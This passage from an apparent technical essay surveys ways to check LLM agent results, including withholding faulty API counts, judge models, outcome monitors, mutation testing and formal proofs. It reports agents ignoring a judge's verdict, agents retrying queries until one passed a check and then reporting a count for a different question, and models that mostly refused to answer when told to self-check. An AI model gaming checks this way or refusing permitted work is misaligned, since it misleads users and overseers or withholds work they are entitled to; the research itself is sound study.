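Another experiment tested the effects of evidence and enforcement separately. A second model judged each result with or without the counts from the extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an instruction that the harness enforced.

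| | Verdict is advice: wrong answers (%) | Harness enforces verdict: wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the extra counts | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Judge sees the extra counts | 71.2 | 6.1 |

The fix worked only when the judge saw the extra counts and agents could not ignore its verdict. Without the counts, the judge had no evidence of the fault, as with any fault that leaves no trace in the response. With them, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but agents that were free to ignore the verdict still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those cases. A better detector alone would therefore not have solved the problem.

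Hiding the failed count, as SilentGuard does, also matters. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, with a high of 24.8% for one model. In about half of those wrong answers, the agent had kept trying different queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question from the one asked.

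### Newer models and self-checking

Dip and colleagues later ran some of the same tests on three GPT-5.6 models. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of wrong answers under a fault and the second is the percentage of correct answers without a fault.

| Model | No check | Model runs the check itself | Warning, "unknown" allowed | Number withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 / 98.6 | 2.5 / 29.2 | 2.3 / 86.1 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
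| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 / 93.1 | 3.9 / 15.3 | 35.9 / 76.4 | 0.2 / 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 / 84.7 | 6.9 / 16.7 | 45.1 / 73.6 | 1.4 / 95.8 |

Without a check, the faults led these models to wrong answers about as often as they did the open-weight models. When the prompt told the models to run the count check themselves, they almost stopped giving wrong answers, but their average accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues think the models mostly refused to answer. Nobody outside the company can investigate why, because the models ran on its internal platform and the logs are not public.

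The harness ran the same check without that loss. This is a good reason to leave such checks to ordinary code, which does the same arithmetic every time and whose other behavior doesn't become more cautious.

### What withholding costs

Under a fault, SilentGuard answered "unknown" 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from a fault in which the API ignores the word NOT. For example, suppose the agent asks for A and B and correctly gets 60. SilentGuard then checks this by querying for A without B, which also returns 60 because of the fault. The two counts should add up to 150, the total for A. Since they don't, SilentGuard withholds the correct answer.

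Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, "unknown" is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. Withholding is then better than no check if

$$\lambda > \frac{16.4 - 2.4}{74.0 - 1.7} \approx 0.2$$

So on tasks with a fault, SilentGuard is worth using if a wrong count does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. If a quarter of all tasks had a fault, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. Without the check, it would answer 90%, and 24.6% of its answers would be wrong.

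Some faults get past the check. For example, an API that should count only samples labelled "tumor" might also count labels that begin with those letters. It might report 75 records that match and 75 that don't. These add up to the expected 150, so the check passes, but the true count of matches is 60. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault after they had finished the system and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults that kept the sums consistent.

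The check can also fail when the API is working properly. If 10 of the 150 records have no value for B, a database may leave them out of both groups, so the two counts add up to 60 + 80 = 140. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

Dip and colleagues tried repairing the count instead of withholding it. The harness recalculated a failed count through other queries and released the result if it passed a check of its own. On the faults they had designed it for, 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% wrong. On the 216 cases with new faults, it gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified repairs. For one of these new faults, in which part of the database timed out, repair raised the number of wrong answers from 20 to 34 out of 36. A false number labelled "verified" is worse than the original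 failure because the label discourages anyone from looking further.

### When the agent can correct its request

Withholding an answer is best only when no correct answer is available. When Dip and colleagues put one wrong filter name in the documentation of nine public APIs, SilentGuard cut the open-weight models' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised their correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. It cut the GPT-5.6 models' wrong answers from 57.8% to 8.9%.

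Nearly all of that came from a much simpler check. Before sending a request, the harness looked up each parameter in the API's published list and returned an error if the name wasn't there. With this check alone, 21.0% of answers were still wrong. The error makes the failure visible, so the agent can fix the name and try again.

Checking parameter names against a list doesn't catch a valid parameter with a badly formatted value. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, all the answers were wrong even with this check. In another test, the harness changed the filter's value and checked whether the count changed, since a filter that makes no difference has probably been ignored. With this test, wrong answers fell to 20.0%, but correct answers reached only 2.9%.

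For brief faults, sending every call twice works better than SilentGuard. On ToolMaze tasks where only the first call returned bad data, it had a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But the method also repeated actions such as bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, so it is safe only for calls that read data.

### Warnings that offer another route

*Outcome Monitors* describes a system that warns the agent about suspect results and lets it decide how to respond. The system learns rules from runs without faults, for example that a price is always positive or that a returned order number matches the one requested. If a result breaks a rule, the system leaves the result in place and adds a warning that identifies the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use.

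On 80 ToolMaze workflows with silent faults, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%, averaged over two DeepSeek V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models. The gain came on top of the agents' standard prompt, which already told them to inspect unexpected results. In a separate experiment, a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Describing what was wrong made no measurable difference, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

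This helps explain why the plain warning in SilentGuard's tests failed. The agent was told not to trust the count but was given no other way to get one. When Dip and colleagues named recovery tools in the warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%. Most of the improvement still came from the agent answering "unknown", because no tool in their catalogue could reliably get the right count. ToolMaze, by contrast, often has a working substitute.

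Learned rules also need a visible sign of a fault. In the catalogue tasks, they raised an alarm in only 3.5% of the runs with a fault, since 150 is a normal count. *Outcome Monitors* reports a similar limit in a test with faults based on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the types of rule. The system caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

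False alarms are a risk even though the agent can ignore them. Among 114 pairs of runs without a fault, five tasks succeeded only with the system on and five only with it off. These differences could be due to chance, but the system had no net benefit in these runs, so its usefulness depends on how often tools fail.

### Running each test on the old and new code

A code change provides its own material for comparison, because the old version of the program still exists. The harness can run every existing test on both versions and record which lines each test executes. Take the shipping example again, in which orders under 50 now cost 5 more:

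| Test | Old code | New code | Runs changed lines? | State of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total(30) == 30` | Pass | Fail | Yes | Breaking |
| `total(30) >= 30` | Pass | Pass | Yes | Stale |
| `total(80) == 80` | Pass | Pass | Yes | Sound |
| A test of date formats | Pass | Pass | No | Unaffected |

The breaking test shows up as a failure, and the date test can be set aside. The remaining tests run changed lines but pass on both versions. Any stale test that still reaches the changed code must be among them.

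The same group contains sound tests. `total(80) == 80` passes both times because large orders should cost the same as before. It protects against mistakenly charging shipping on every order. The two runs aren't enough to distinguish it from the stale test, because the difference depends on what the developer intended, which neither version of the code records.

The shorter list is still valuable because a larger share of the agent's flags would be correct. In the earlier example with 5 stale tests among 1,000, the agent caught 80% of the stale tests and flagged 5% of the sound ones, so only about 7% of its flags were correct. Suppose 60 of those tests run the changed lines and pass on both versions, including all 5 stale ones. On that list, the same agent would make 4 correct flags and about 3 wrong ones, so nearly 60% of its flags would be correct. The gain would be smaller in practice because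 the remaining sound tests are the ones most closely related to the change, and the agent would probably flag more than 5% of them.

Recording intermediate values could shorten the list again. In the jsoup test `unwrap()`, logging the HTML before and after `stripNewlines()` would show that the change reached the test but disappeared before the assertion. In `total(80) == 80`, no such difference appears. The logs still wouldn't settle whether `unwrap()` should check line breaks.

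The method also has gaps. It should record coverage on both the old and new versions, or it will miss tests that ran a line the developer has deleted. It can't detect that a test is missing. And if a tax rate changes in law but nobody updates the code, the method has no new version to compare with the old one.

Shang and colleagues make the related suggestion that future agents look for gaps in coverage and infer from the code change what the program is now supposed to do. The two runs do not establish this intended behavior.

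### Mutation testing

Running a test on the old code shows whether it notices one particular change. Mutation testing, which inserts small faults (mutants) on purpose, asks the same question about many invented changes. This table applies the three faults from the earlier shipping example to the two tests that passed on both versions and to an updated one:

| Fault | `total(30) >= 30` (stale) | `total(80) == 80` (sound) | `total(30) == 35` (updated) |
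|---|---|---|---|
| Fee is 500 instead of 5 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Fee applies to large orders instead of small ones | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Fee is subtracted instead of added | Detected | Missed | Detected |

The stale test and the sound test each detect one fault in three. A low score for a single test doesn't prove that it is stale, because a sound test with a narrow purpose can score just as low.

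The results are more informative about the tests as a group. Neither existing test fails when the fee is 500, so nothing in the project checks how large the fee is. An agent now has a specific fault to catch. It can tighten an old test or write a new one until some test fails on the faulty copy but passes on the real code, which restores the kind of feedback agents already use well.

No test can detect a mutant that behaves the same as the original code. If prices are whole numbers, replacing `price < 50` with `price <= 49` creates such a mutant. An agent told to catch every mutant would waste time on it or write a test that makes no sense. Someone also has to decide whether a detectable fault matters.

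Yu and colleagues measured how much deliberate faults help expose bad agent patches on SWE-bench Verified when a language model writes both the faults and the tests. Covering lines that the first new tests had not run exposed bad patches in only 8 more tasks. Adding tests that rejected deliberately wrong patches exposed bad agent patches in another 53 tasks. With all the tests in place, the best agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

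When they repeated the exercise on 150 Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the new tests exposed bad patches in 97 tasks (64.7%). So the weakness isn't limited to one benchmark or language. These results concern tests that accept wrong patches, not tests that later code changes made stale. Mutation testing should help with stale tests too, since both kinds run the code without checking enough of what it does.

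### Running the reviewer's own fix

Execution can also help with false alarms. Models that review code often reject correct programs, and when asked they will supply a fix. Jin and Chen treat that fix as evidence. Their filter runs both the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests, plus extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. It then handles four cases:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
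|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, since the fix did damage |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the model again, up to twice |

Averaged over five models, wrongful rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The models accepted slightly more buggy code, up from 3.7% to 4.6% on HumanEval. The HumanEval averages imply that d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.7. Running the code helped the models tell good programs from bad ones, whereas changing the prompt had mostly moved their threshold for rejecting code.

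Running the original matters as much as running the fix, because testing the fix alone can't show that the original was wrong. The Codex agent in Farrag's study almost always tested only its own rewrite.

However, the filter had a big advantage in this experiment. The benchmark's tests define which programs count as correct, so every correct program passes them. Ordinary projects have no such tests, and an outdated test could make the filter harmful. In the earlier tax example, the rate has risen to 25% but the code and its test still use 20%. If a reviewer notices and proposes the right fix, the original code passes the old test and the fixed code fails it. A filter that relied on this test would reject the fix as harmful and discard a correct warning about a silent failure.

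### Predicting which tests need maintenance

Running tests is slow in large projects, and some tests can't easily run on an old version. *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction*, published in July 2026, presents MAST, a system that predicts which tests need work without running them. A model first predicts whether a code change requires test maintenance. If it does, MAST makes three lists of possibly affected tests: those that call the changed methods, those that share words with the change, and those whose summaries describe something similar. One model merges the lists, and another compares each remaining test with the code change and removes those that seem irrelevant.

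The researchers tested MAST on 21 Java projects at the telecommunications company Ericsson, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. These results are for commits in which developers had updated tests. The d′ values are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning only | 36.7 | 70.8 | 1.7 |
| Shared words only | 39.5 | 45.8 | 1.4 |
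| Method calls only | 50.2 | 59.0 | 1.8 |
| All three merged | 35.5 | 77.8 | 1.9 |
| All three merged, then checked | 62.1 | 61.3 | 2.1 |

Combining the sources helps, since the full system has the highest d′. But it improves only modestly on looking at method calls alone, and a good part of its higher precision comes from flagging fewer tests. In a typical commit, MAST flags four tests correctly and two by mistake, and misses two. The researchers recommend it as an aid to developers, not a replacement for their judgement.

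MAST usually leaves tests alone when no change is needed. On commits where developers had changed no tests, it flagged about 1% of them, compared with 7% for the version that relied only on similarity of meaning. Agents on TEBench had particular trouble with small tasks, so first deciding whether to change anything could help there too.

MAST's F1 of 61.7% is higher than any agent's overall score on TEBench, but the scores aren't comparable. The Ericsson projects are small, with at most 118 tests on average, and about 9% of the tests needed an update. This higher base rate makes good precision much easier to achieve. The answer key also combines tests that fail with tests that still pass, so the study can't show how well MAST finds the ones that still pass. A sensible next step would be to run each test on both versions of the code and give the results to MAST's final check. That would remove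 the breaking tests, so the model would judge only the silent cases.

### Machine-checked proofs

Tests check selected inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input within a stated limit. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof is valid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The rejection is an execution signal, and an accepted proof covers every case within the specification.

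Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

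This is a much stronger guarantee than a set of passing tests, but it mostly covers failures that would otherwise raise an error. A library could return the wrong number every time and never crash. To rule that out, the specification would have to state the right number.

A specification can also go stale in the same way as a test. Suppose someone proves that the shipping function never returns less than the price:

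$$\text{total}(p) \ge p \quad \text{for every price } p$$

This was true both before and after the shop introduced its fee, so the checker accepts a proof for both versions. It would also accept one for a fee of 500. A specification that gave the exact total would have failed as soon as the code changed, and somebody would have had to update it. If the shop then decided to charge 6 and nobody changed the code or the specification, the proof would remain valid but the price would be wrong.
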